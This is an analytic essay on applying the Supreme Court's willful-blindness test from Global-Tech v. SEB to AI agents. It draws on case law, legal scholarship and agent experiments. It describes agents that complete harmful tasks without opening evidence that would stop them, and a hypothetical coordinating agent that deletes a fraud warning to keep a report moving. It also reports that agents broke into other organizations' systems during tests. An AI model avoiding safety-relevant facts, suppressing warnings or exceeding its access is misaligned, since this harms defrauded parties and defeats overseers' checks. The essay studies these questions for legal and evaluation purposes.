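# Applying the legal test for willful blindness to AI agents

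## The two-part test and the case that set it

Willful blindness began as a doctrine in English criminal law, and American courts use it against people who deliberately avoid learning an incriminating fact. The US Supreme Court defined it in two parts in 2011, in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a patent dispute over a deep fryer. A person is willfully blind to a fact if they believe it is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The question is whether an AI agent could meet this definition, and what evidence would show that it did.

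Suppose a company has an AI agent pay its suppliers' invoices, and one invoice arrives with new bank details. In its reasoning, the agent writes that a sudden change of account often means fraud and that this one looks suspicious. The same folder holds a file with the supplier's confirmed account number, but the agent pays without opening it. If a human clerk had done this, a lawyer would ask how likely the clerk thought fraud was, and whether the clerk left the file shut in order to stay ignorant. The lawyer could ask the same questions about the agent, but it is much less clear what would count as an answer.

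Agents already show the outward behavior in this example in tests. *SEAM* (2026) reports experiments on agents that operate a computer through its screen. Sometimes the fact that made a task harmful was in an extra email that the task didn't require the agent to open. Agents opened that email in 0% of runs in one set and 6% in another, and completed the harmful action in 98.7% and 92.7%, respectively. In eight of the nine runs in which an agent opened the email, it stopped, so looking would probably have made a difference. These figures do not show that the agents suspected anything, and an agent with no suspicion is not willfully blind, however easy it would have been to look. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) covers a more direct version of the choice, in which models decide whether to inspect safety evidence before a deployment.

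Legal writing close to this question is mostly about the people who build or use AI rather than the AI agent itself. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, applies *Global-Tech* to companies that use AI and treats a firm as willfully blind when it is aware that a fact is highly probable and deliberately declines to run an easy, reliable query that would settle it. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) considers a bot whose programmer has told it to scrape every page of a website except the terms of service. It argues that the law should treat the deployer as having notice of those terms, since nobody can deliberately avoid a page without knowing it is there. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) addresses the agent more directly, describing willful blindness as an agent's refusal to acknowledge a state of the world that would otherwise implicate it in a crime.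 That description does not separately address how probable the agent thought the fact was or what it did to avoid learning it. Applying both parts of the Court's test to an agent therefore requires combining legal definitions with experiments that researchers ran for other reasons, and much of the connection between them is inference.

### The deep fryer

According to the Court's opinion, published on FindLaw, the French appliance maker SEB invented a home fryer with a plastic outer housing that stayed cool, and obtained a US patent on the design in 1991. In 1997 Sunbeam, an American competitor, asked the Hong Kong manufacturer Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech Appliances, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong that had no US patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market. Pentalpha copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired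 an attorney to study whether it had the right to sell its fryer, but did not tell him it had copied SEB's design. The attorney did not find SEB's patent, and in August 1997 he wrote a letter stating that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. Pentalpha began selling fryers to Sunbeam that month.

SEB sued Sunbeam in March 1998, and Sunbeam told Pentalpha about the suit in April. Pentalpha went on to sell to two other American retailers. After settling with Sunbeam, SEB sued Pentalpha, claiming among other things that it had actively induced its customers to infringe the patent. US law treats inducing infringement as a separate wrong from infringing directly. A jury found for SEB in 2006 and set a royalty of $4.65 million.

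SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent when it made the sales before April 1998. Pentalpha's lawyer, Dunnegan, wrote in the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to take the case, that both sides agreed it had not known. The Court held that inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent. That holding alone might have spared Pentalpha liability for the early sales. But the Court also held that proof of willful blindness satisfies the knowledge requirement, and Pentalpha lost by eight votes to one. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) describes the ruling as the Court's first to let willful blindness meet a statutory requirement of knowledge, and as setting a standard that also applies in federal criminal cases. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful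 blindness is not knowledge.

### The two requirements and the evidence for each

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, set out two requirements. A defendant "must subjectively believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists" and "must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". Below, "belief prong" and "avoidance prong" refer to these requirements, and "critical fact" refers to the fact in question. In *Global-Tech*, the critical fact was that a US patent covered SEB's fryer. "Subjectively" means that the defendant must actually hold the belief, so it isn't enough that a sensible person in the same position would have held it.

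The Court inferred belief from what Pentalpha knew about the product. Pentalpha's chief executive, John Sham, had testified that the company did "market research" and gathered as much information as it could. It therefore knew that SEB's fryer was an innovation in the American market and that sales were growing. Its decision to copy all but the cosmetic features showed that it thought the technology was advanced and valuable in that market. The Court did not state the final inference, that a manufacturer who thinks a rival's design is new and profitable will usually also think the rival has patented it.

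The choice of an overseas model bears on both prongs. Sham was a named inventor on numerous US patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack US markings, so the unmarked casing gave him no reason to think a patent less likely. Copying an overseas model also meant that Pentalpha would not see a patent number. O'Toole (2011), in *Patently Unusual*, a white-collar defense lawyer's commentary on the ruling, counts this choice among the active efforts to avoid knowledge. The opinion lists the facts in order of weight, without sorting them by prong, and concludes that they suffice "taken together".

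The most important fact was that Sham did not tell the attorney that Pentalpha had copied SEB's fryer. If the attorney had known, he could have started his search with SEB's patents. The Court wrote that it could not "fathom" why Sham would withhold this information except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability" in case someone later accused the company of infringement. A lawyer had asked Sham whether the attorney would have done better with the information, and Sham had replied only that a patent search is not an "easy job".

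An inference of this kind depends on ruling out other explanations. Dunnegan gave a less incriminating account, in which Pentalpha bought and studied various fryers on the Hong Kong market, including SEB's, and did not tell the attorney which ones it had used. On that account, Pentalpha may just have been careless in briefing its lawyer. It is still odd that a company paying for a search would withhold the most useful lead.

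The Court did not have to choose between these accounts. It read the evidence in the light most favorable to the verdict and said that a jury "could have easily found" willful blindness. No jury had applied the new test to Pentalpha. The trial judge had told the jurors to ask whether the company "knew or should have known" that it was inducing infringement, and the Court refused to send the case back because Pentalpha had not challenged that instruction in the court of appeals. *Global-Tech* is therefore good authority on what the two prongs are, and it supplies one set of facts that satisfies them, but it is much less help on the minimum that would satisfy them. O'Toole noticed this within months and predicted that later cases would have to settle which other acts count as efforts to avoid knowledge.

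### Why indifference to a known risk was too little

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, had ruled against Pentalpha under a standard that was easier to meet. The court asked whether the company had shown "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk" that SEB held a patent, and it called such indifference a form of actual knowledge. The Supreme Court upheld the result but rejected the standard, for two reasons that match the two prongs.

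A known risk can fall short of a high probability. Anyone who makes kitchen appliances knows there is some chance that a patent covers part of the product, but may think the chance is small. Indifference also falls short of active effort, since a person can be indifferent by doing nothing. Dunnegan had argued in the petition that, under the Federal Circuit's standard, a company that ran no patent search could lose for ignoring the risk that a search would have found something. The petition also argued that a company that ran a search without hiring a lawyer could lose for ignoring the risk that a lawyer would have caught a mistake. Even a company with a lawyer's opinion could lose, because such opinions usually warn that a jury might disagree.

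Both courts relied on the defendant's failure to tell its attorney about the copying. Mondaq (2010) quotes the Federal Circuit's view that such a failure is "highly suggestive" of deliberate indifference. The Supreme Court applied a stricter test to the same evidence and treated the failure as a step to avoid knowledge.

The Court said that the lower courts already appeared to agree on its two requirements. Older cases do contain the idea of willful blindness. In *Spurr v. United States* (1899), the Court had said that a bank officer willfully certifies a bad check if he "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" of whether the customer has money in the bank. Lawyers usually trace the modern doctrine to *United States v. Jewell* (1976), in which a man accepted $100 to drive a car from Mexico into the United States and said he had not known about the 100 pounds of marijuana in it. The usual justification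 in such cases is that people who shield themselves from clear evidence are as blameworthy as people who know. But O'Toole found that few if any courts had required separate proof of deliberate actions, and that virtually none had contrasted willful blindness with recklessness. In O'Toole's view, the requirement of deliberate actions was the real novelty, and it made the doctrine considerably harder to use.

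### Four states of mind and one used car

Willful blindness is a mental state that ranks between knowledge and recklessness, with negligence lowest. The Court took its descriptions of recklessness and negligence from the *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Alito's opinion used a salesman with a damaged car to show that the word "induce" is ambiguous. The same salesman can illustrate the four mental states if the critical fact is that the car has a cracked frame.

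| State of mind | What it requires | The salesman |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Awareness that the fact exists | He has read the workshop report on the cracked frame, and sells the car anyway. |
| Willful blindness | Belief that the fact is highly probable, and deliberate action to avoid learning it | The car pulls hard to one side and cost him absurdly little, so he is nearly sure the frame is cracked. He tells his mechanic to change the oil and keep the car off the lift. |
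| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | He knows that a fair number of cars from this auction have been in crashes. He has no special suspicion of this one, and sells it unchecked. |
| Negligence | Failure to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk that one should have noticed | Frame damage never crosses his mind, though any careful dealer would have checked. |

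The reckless salesman is aware of a risk but not of a high probability, and he gave the mechanic no instruction. The negligent salesman is not even aware of the risk. For both states, the *Model Penal Code* also requires a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so a small oversight does not qualify.

The table leaves out a salesman who is nearly sure that the frame is cracked, gives the mechanic no instructions, and never asks. Under the Court's wording, he is willfully blind only if not asking can count as a deliberate action, which lawyers dispute. The *Model Penal Code* treats him more severely. Section 2.02(7) has no avoidance requirement, so being aware that a fact is highly probable is enough to establish knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes that the fact does not exist. The agent with the invoice is in this salesman's position, because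 it did not open the file but did nothing to hide it or keep anyone else from reading it.

### Where the evidence could lie in an agent

A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to produce more text. A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools (such as a search, a payment system or a command that opens a file), reading the results and choosing what to do next. Evidence about the agent's state could come from three places. The first is its behavior, which the surrounding software can log step by step. In the invoice case, the log would include a folder listing with the file's name but no later step that opened the file. The second is the reasoning trace, which is the text the model writes while working out what to do, before it answers or acts. The third is its internal representations, which are patterns in the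 activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs. These patterns carry information about, for example, whether an invoice is fraudulent.

The jurors in *Global-Tech* had only Pentalpha's conduct and Sham's testimony as evidence. Kennedy remarked in his dissent that a jury "lacks direct access to the defendant's mind" and must often infer knowledge from conduct. An agent's log resembles the evidence of conduct and is usually more complete. A reasoning trace resembles notes Sham might have written to himself in 1997, which would have helped SEB more than anything he said at trial. But this comparison may be misleading because, as Perrier points out, it is often unclear whether such traces contribute to a model's decisions or are a superfluous by-product. Internal representations have no counterpart in *Global-Tech*. They might reveal that the model contained information about the fraud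 even where the trace never mentions it, though a system can carry information about a fact without believing it.

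## Whether an AI agent has beliefs and purposes the test can examine

A court could use the two-part test to hold an AI agent liable, or to hold liable its principal, the person or organization it acts for. A researcher or customer could also use the test to describe and grade what an agent did, without deciding liability. For example, a company choosing between two payment agents would want to know whether either one avoids opening files when it suspects fraud, even if nobody could sue the agent.

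A court can hold an AI agent liable only if a law binds the agent. It can hold the principal liable if there is evidence of the principal's own state of mind, or if a rule makes the principal responsible for what the agent did. Someone who only wants to grade the agent's conduct needs a clear definition of willful blindness and a way to tell whether the agent meets it. Unless a case rests entirely on the principal's state of mind, the agent must also have something that can count as a belief and a purpose, and some lawyers and philosophers doubt that an AI agent can have these.

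### The legal position of AI agents

American law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) says that telling an AI to follow the law is currently like telling a cow to follow it. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided *Amazon v. Perplexity*, an early appellate case on an AI agent's conduct.

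Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, over the AI agent in Perplexity's web browser, Comet. In March 2026 a district court, which called the agent the Assistant, granted an injunction against Perplexity. According to *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, when a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in the store. Perplexity then declined to send the identifying label that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant.

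The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They concluded that the user, rather than the Assistant, was accessing Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the Act could turn ordinary users into criminals.

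During oral argument, Judge John Hinderaker asked "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a report carried by Stockopedia. The panel did not need to answer. The law firm ZwillGen takes the opinion to mean that an AI agent cannot intentionally access a computer under the Act, but that conclusion follows from the meaning of "whoever". An agent with humanlike intentions would still fall outside the statute, so the ruling is not evidence that agents lack intentions.

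The ruling is also narrow. The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. Yona reports that Amazon petitioned for a rehearing by the full court, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then amended its complaint, and now alleges that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company told the Ninth Circuit (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). On December 1 a judge trimmed the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The parties are still arguing over whether the company or its users did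 the accessing, and nobody proposes to hold the Assistant responsible.

European regulators have been more willing to describe an AI system as having purposes. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices forbid "purposefully manipulative techniques", and the ban covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, cite the guidelines alongside an American case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, about a chatbot that allegedly caused a teenager's suicide. The district court declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, and gave serious weight to the view that speech must come from a human who has chosen to express something.

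### Reaching the principal through the agent

Employers are liable for the torts their employees commit at work, under a rule called respondeat superior. Some scholars want to extend the rule to the principals of AI agents. But O'Keefe points out that the rule applies only if the employee has committed a tort. An AI agent that owes no legal duties cannot commit one, so the rule would not make its principal liable.

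Offenses that require intent leave a similar gap. In the summer of 2026, news emerged that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general view that neither company is likely to have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, partly because the Act requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. If the law treats the agent as a tool and no person made the decision, nobody had the required intent.

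O'Keefe would close the gap by making agents "legal actors", entities that have legal duties but need not have any rights. Some workshop participants objected that this would draw attention away from the developers. Others thought duties without rights would be unworkable, since a fair hearing on whether an agent broke the law might require giving it a lawyer and an appeal.

The alternative is to say that an agent broke the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe calls this the fictive approach. It requires no new legislation, and it may be enough for grading an agent's conduct. O'Keefe's main objection is that agents may soon do things no human could, such as reading dozens of books a day, handing tasks to copies of themselves or erasing their own memories. The comparison already works poorly for willful blindness. If a clerk suspects fraud but doesn't open the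 relevant file, that looks suspicious because checking would take only a few seconds. An agent could read the file even faster, but its developer may have trained it to open as few files as possible. In that case, leaving the file unopened is much weaker evidence of deliberate avoidance.

### The objection that a model has no mental states

A person who thinks that none of this can work for a language model might argue as follows:

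1. Willful blindness requires an actual belief and a deliberate purpose.
2. Beliefs and purposes are mental states, so only something with a mind can have them.
3. A language model has no mind, because all it does is compute which text should come next.
4. A language-model agent therefore cannot be willfully blind, and anyone who describes it that way is treating a machine as a person.

*Law-Following AI*, a law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, considers a version of this argument. The article argues that the law should require developers to design agents that obey the law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. That plan would fail for many laws if agents could not have the mental states those laws mention.

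The requirement of an actual belief is hard to dispute, since the Supreme Court wrote "subjectively" into its test. Switching to another level of fault would not help much. According to the article, every level in the *Model Penal Code* except negligence depends on what the defendant was aware of or was trying to do, and even negligence often depends partly on what the person knew.

The weaker step is the claim that beliefs and purposes require a mind. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that many of the mental states in law are plausibly functional, meaning that a state counts as an intention because of what it does. An intention might largely consist of a plan or disposition to take actions that further some end and to avoid actions that would frustrate it. Something could have that disposition without being conscious. The same approach can extend to belief. A suspicion of fraud would be a state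 that is caused by signs of fraud and makes the agent more likely to warn someone, wait or check.

This reply also weakens the claim that a model only computes text. The claim is roughly right about the mechanism, but a description of a clerk's neurons would also leave out suspicion, though a clerk can be suspicious. The mechanism therefore doesn't rule out beliefs, but this doesn't show that models have them. The functional view also settles little about any particular agent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that developers try to instill intention-like dispositions when they train a model on human feedback. That describes the developers' aim, and even an agent firmly disposed to finish its tasks may have no disposition to keep itself ignorant.

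*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, by Hal Ashton, defines direct, oblique and ulterior intent precisely enough that someone could test an algorithm for each. Roughly, an agent directly intends a result it aims for, and obliquely intends a side effect it foresees but doesn't aim for. An agent that skips a file to save time may foresee that it will stay ignorant, but it intends that ignorance at most obliquely. The avoidance prong seems to require that the agent skip the file in order to stay ignorant.

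### Setting the question aside

O'Keefe and colleagues' second reply is that the law may not need to depend on whether agents really have mental states. It could instead use whichever way of inferring or assigning them best protects people. Courts similarly attribute guilty states of mind to corporations, despite long-standing philosophical complaints, because it is useful to tell blameworthy companies from blameless ones.

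The article suggests that a court might presume an agent "knows" whatever information it received while running, and perhaps whatever its training data often repeated. The court could treat the reasoning trace like a person's written explanation of what they were doing, though the article warns against inferring innocence from a trace with nothing incriminating in it. The court might also use evidence from inside the model. The article predicts that the best course in hard cases will often be to let judges and juries weigh all of this along with the agent's instructions and usual behavior.

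The presumption about received information is easy to apply, but it misses willful blindness. In the invoice case, the agent received the file's name but not the account number inside, so the presumption would not treat it as knowing the account number, which is the critical fact. A rule for willful blindness would have to infer from what the agent received what it suspected, and then why it didn't look further.

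The larger problem with assigning mental states for their usefulness is that doing so provides no information about the agent. A court that wants to compensate a victim can reasonably presume that an agent was suspicious, but a company cannot use that presumption to predict what its agent will do with next month's invoices. Someone grading an agent's conduct has to find out whether the agent was in fact suspicious.

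O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest leaving out the mental state. Their example is a hypothetical offense called "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk, which an agent would commit by making a false statement when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm. This works for false statements, which are harmful whatever the speaker believed, but it works badly for willful blindness. Not opening a file is a harmless act that agents and clerks perform routinely, and only the suspicion behind it makes it wrong. Without the suspicion, the remaining question is whether the agent should have looked, which is a question of negligence.

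Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would accept that result. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that AI agents don't have intentions the way humans do, so the law should apply objective standards of conduct and hold the people and companies behind the agents accountable. O'Keefe and colleagues quote their principle that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". This is probably a better rule for an unpaid supplier than any based on willful blindness, because the supplier would only have to show that a careful payer would have checked the account number, not what the agent believed.

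But an objective standard treats an agent that suspected fraud and avoided checking the same as one that never noticed the new bank details, even though the two need different fixes. A developer could fix the inattentive agent by making it better at spotting fraud. That might do nothing for the other agent, or might even give it more suspicions to avoid checking.

Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang take a middle position with their concept of "operational agency". They treat an AI's mind as a legal fiction and use features of the system that courts can observe to trace fault to the humans involved. How strongly the system pursues goals stands in for intent, its ability to predict outcomes for foresight, and its safety measures for the care it took. These features would help with the belief prong, since an agent that is good at predicting fraud is more likely to have predicted it this time.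 They help less with the avoidance prong, because an agent that pursues its goal single-mindedly will skip files it doesn't need, whether or not it is trying to avoid learning what is in them.

### Two accounts of belief

The functional reply does not specify what evidence would show that an agent has a belief. Philosophers give different answers, which lead to different investigations.

On one account, which the workshop proceedings call interpretivism, to have a belief is to behave in a pattern that the belief explains. The best-known version is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we attribute beliefs and desires to something and predict that it will do what would be rational given them. On this view, if the predictions are consistently accurate and no simpler description predicts as well, the attributions are correct, and there is no further fact about whether it really has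 those beliefs and desires.

Someone who holds this view would not convict the invoice agent on a single run. The agent may have left the file unopened because it suspected fraud and preferred not to know, but it may equally well have never thought about the file. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would put the agent in other situations where they would lead to different behavior. The investigator might ask the agent how likely fraud is, let it hold the payment without hurting its task, or put the confirmed account number directly into its instructions so that it could not avoid seeing it. If the agent calls fraud likely, holds the payment when doing so doesn't hurt its task, and leaves the file shut only when opening it might stop the task, its behavior is hard to explain without a suspicion.

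Under Dennett's approach, an investigator who says that an agent avoided relevant information must also name a goal that the information threatened, because rational agents normally want relevant information. The obvious candidate is finishing the task. In the *SEAM* experiments, agents that opened the extra email nearly always stopped, so opening it did threaten that goal. But the threat could be an agent's reason for leaving the email unopened only if the agent expected it.

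On the other account, a belief is an internal state that forms in response to evidence for a fact, carries the information that the fact is likely, and guides the agent's decisions. An investigator would look for an internal representation of fraud risk, perhaps with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read such information from a model's activations. The investigator would also have to show that the representation becomes stronger when the signs of fraud do, and that altering it changes what the agent does. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom O'Keefe and colleagues cite, has challenged researchers to build a "thought logging" system that would record an AI's beliefs, desires and subjective probabilities over time. Such a system, if it worked, would provide this kind of evidence.

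The workshop proceedings contrast interpretivism with a realism concerned with the mental state "as subjectively experienced by that subject". This view requires more than the internal-state account, which does not mention experience. The difference matters for AI because someone who is certain that models experience nothing could still accept that they have internal states that play the role of beliefs.

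The two accounts will often agree, but they could disagree about willful blindness. Suppose developers have trained an agent to sound confident and never raise doubts. It might contain a representation of fraud risk that affects only which files it opens. On the internal-state account, that could count as a belief, though a rather minimal one. Someone looking for a pattern of behavior might find nothing to explain, unless one of the test situations happened to reveal the suspicion.

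The workshop organizers polled participants, who split evenly between realism and interpretivism for humans but mostly favored some form of interpretivism for AI. Many remained skeptical about attributing mental states to AI at all. The poll is a weak guide to wider opinion because it covered scholars who had chosen to attend a workshop on law-following AI. Interpretivism is also easier to use in court, because jurors already infer states of mind from conduct. For grading an agent, though, internal evidence seems worth the extra work, since it might distinguish suspicion from inattention when behavior doesn't.

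### The model, the instance and the system

Anyone looking for a belief must first decide what might hold it. "The agent" could refer to the model, which is the trained network that a developer may run thousands of times at once. It could also refer to one instance, a single run with its own instructions and its own record of what it has read and done, or to a system of several instances that pass work to one another. No doctrine yet exists for when several instances of the same model count as one actor, though O'Keefe notes that the law may need one.

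*Amazon v. Perplexity* shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as part of an agent. The Assistant worked in a browser on the user's computer but took its instructions from Perplexity's servers. According to a passage of the opinion reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), it "cannot operate wholly independently". If the Assistant had suspected something about a seller, the suspicion would have arisen from a screenshot on Perplexity's servers and affected clicks on the user's computer.

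The test for willful blindness applies most naturally to a single instance of a model. A model may have learned in training that a sudden change of bank details often means fraud, and every instance then shares that general knowledge. But only an instance that reads a particular invoice can suspect that invoice. A second instance that pays a different supplier a minute later has no such suspicion. Treating the whole model as the believer would attribute the first instance's suspicion to instances that never saw the invoice.

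The model is a better unit than the single instance for assessing dispositions. If instances of a model regularly avoid opening files when they suspect fraud, the tendency comes from training, and the developer can correct it in training. An investigator can also run many instances from the same starting point, which no court can do with a human defendant. These runs show what the model tends to do, but they do not by themselves show what one instance suspected when it paid the invoice.

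The test is harder to apply to a system of several agents, because one instance may hold the suspicion while another takes the relevant step. Courts have long faced this problem with companies.

### How courts decide what a company knows

English courts traditionally look for a "directing mind", a person senior enough for their state of mind to count as the company's. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket had advertised washing powder at a reduced price after the cheaper packs ran out. The store manager was at fault for not checking, but the House of Lords held that he was too junior to be the company's directing mind, and Tesco escaped conviction. Under this rule, the same person must hold the belief and make the decision. The rule also favors large companies, whose senior people often have little direct knowledge of the facts.

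American courts usually attribute to a company what its employees know within the scope of their jobs, and some have also combined what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash using several smaller checks at once, and the bank failed to file the reports that federal law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. If one employee knew about the reporting rule and another knew about the withdrawals, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved the instruction.

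That case is less useful on the avoidance prong. The bank's failure to report also had to be willful, and the judge told the jury that "flagrant organizational indifference" could make it so. The Supreme Court later decided in *Global-Tech* that indifference is not enough for willful blindness. Another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, refused to add employees' knowledge together to establish a guilty state of mind in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010). That case arose under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government that counts deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The judges thought combining knowledge would make companies liable when no employee had the required state of mind.

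The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, whom O'Keefe and colleagues quote, proposes that jurors treat a company as a single agent and infer its state of mind from the circumstances of its conduct. The Supreme Court read Pentalpha's conduct in a similar way, and the approach could apply to a system of AI agents without much change. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite Erin Sheley, who doubts that jurors' intuitions about the link between conduct and state of mind are reliable when the defendant isn't human. This objection seems at least as strong for AI agents, which jurors have had less time to get used to.

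Perrier's *Operationalising Extended Cognition* offers a formal model that measures a company's knowledge of a fact by how easily and reliably its information systems can establish it. A company whose systems can settle a question in seconds, with a low and tested error rate, may count as knowing the answer even if no employee has it in mind. On this model, a company is willfully blind if it is aware that a fact is highly probable and deliberately declines to run a query that would settle the question.

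### One agent suspects and another files the report

Suppose the company with the invoice now uses three agents. A screening agent reads each invoice and writes notes. A filing agent sends the company's auditor a monthly list of payments and certifies that the company has found no sign of fraud in them. A coordinating agent passes work between them. The screening agent has written that the changed bank details are 90% likely to be fraudulent. Comparing the new account number with the confirmed one would take two seconds and give the right answer 99 times in 100. The filing agent makes this comparison only when a payment arrives with a warning. This payment arrives without one, so the filing agent certifies the list without making the comparison, though the money has gone to a thief.

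The query is clearly easy and reliable by Perrier's criteria. The company is aware of the high probability if the screening agent's note counts as the company's awareness. A New Jersey case cited by O'Keefe and colleagues gives some support for counting it, because it charges a company with notice of what is in its own records. Whether anyone deliberately declined to make the comparison depends on why the warning never arrived.

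| Why the warning did not arrive | Who believed fraud was highly probable | Who deliberately avoided finding out |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer set up the system to pass on payment lists without notes, and never thought about fraud. | The screening agent | Nobody |
| The coordinating agent read the note, accepted it, and removed it so that the comparison would not hold up the report. | The screening agent and the coordinating agent | The coordinating agent, if holding up the report mattered because of what the comparison might show |
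| A manager who was nearly sure that thieves were receiving some of the payments told the engineer to stop passing on notes, so that nobody would check. | The manager and the screening agent | The manager |

If the engineer never thought about fraud, the agents taken together suspect fraud and certify that they have found none. That looks like willful blindness, but their combined states don't include a decision to stay ignorant. The system is badly designed, and the company may well be negligent. The company would be willfully blind only if courts could combine a belief in one place with an omission in another. *Global-Tech* gives little support for that, because the Court wrote of a single defendant who both believes a fact is likely and avoids learning of it.

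The coordinating agent is a more plausible candidate for willful blindness because it both had the suspicion and stopped the check. Under the directing-mind rule, its state could count as the system's, since it decides what the other agents see. If it removed the note only to save the two seconds each comparison takes, it deliberately declined an easy query. That may satisfy Perrier's wording, but it would not satisfy the Court's, which requires that the action be a way to avoid learning the fact.

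The agents' states of mind hardly matter to whether the manager was willfully blind. A court could infer willful blindness from the instruction and whatever the manager knew about earlier thefts, and could then attribute the manager's state of mind to the company in the ordinary way. Someone grading the agents on the same events would not find them willfully blind, because the screening agent reported its suspicion, the filing agent never had one, and neither did anything to avoid the truth.

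## First part: believing that a fact is highly probable

The belief prong has three elements. The defendant must personally hold the belief, the belief must be about the critical fact, and the defendant must consider that fact highly probable. An AI agent could meet any two of these elements without meeting the third.

A federal appeals court has ruled that jury instructions on willful blindness should not refer to a "reasonable person", because the belief must be the defendant's own. Simons (2022) notes this ruling in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, a law review article that draws on hundreds of recent cases.

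In the invoice case, the critical fact is that the new bank account belongs to a thief. An agent might be 90% sure that something is wrong with the invoice, but assign a 60% probability to a typing error and only 30% to theft. An investigator who asked whether the invoice looked wrong would get the 90% figure, but the legal test concerns the probability of theft.

The third element is how strongly the agent believes something. Philosophers call this strength a credence and express it as a number between 0 and 1, so this agent's credence in theft is 0.3.

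### How high is "high"?

Section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code* requires the person to be "aware of a high probability" that the fact exists, whereas *Global-Tech* requires the defendant to believe that the fact is highly probable. *Global-Tech* also lacks the code's exception for someone who actually believes that the fact does not exist.

The difference between "aware" and "believe" could matter because, as Simons points out, nobody can be aware of something that isn't so. If an agent misreads a date and concludes that an invoice is probably fraudulent, it believes there is a high probability of fraud but is arguably not aware of one, even if the invoice turns out to be fraudulent for some other reason.

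States and courts have treated the provision differently. Delaware's code has almost the same wording, including the exception, as shown in Justia's *§ 255. Knowledge of high probability* (2025). Missouri modeled its criminal code on the *Model Penal Code* but defined knowledge as actual awareness. In *State v. Nations* (on Open Casebook), a Missouri court read that definition as excluding people who deliberately avoid learning a fact. In *United States v. Kaiser* (2010), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit found a jury instruction faulty because it mentioned neither a high probability nor the defendant's actual belief, according to a case list from NACDL, an association of criminal defense lawyers.

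Simons reports that courts almost never define "high probability", and the few explanations he quotes don't put a number on it. One court spoke of facts suggesting that crime was "probably afoot", and another of "a fairly large amount of knowledge". Simons argues that the drafters of the *Model Penal Code* meant more than 50%, and perhaps considerably more. Recklessness under the code already requires awareness of a "substantial" risk, so a high probability must be greater than that. In their commentary, the drafters also describe their rule as narrower than an Ohio statute that required only that a fact be "probable". But they were not consistent. Marcus, in *Model Penal Code section 2.02(7) and willful blindness*, quotes them as saying that they wrote the provision for someone "aware of the probable existence of a material fact", which sounds much like the Ohio rule.

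*Global-Tech* may set an even higher threshold, since the Court said that a willfully blind defendant "can almost be said to have actually known" the facts. The table applies four possible readings to three credences. Its verdicts are inferences, because no court in the cases Simons discusses has ruled on figures like these.

| Reading of "high probability" | Credence 0.5 | Credence 0.7 | Credence 0.9 |
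|---|---|---|---|
| A serious suspicion, even below 50% | Met | Met | Met |
| More likely than not | Not met | Met | Met |
| Considerably more than 50% | Not met | Doubtful | Met |
| Close to certainty | Not met | Not met | Probably met |

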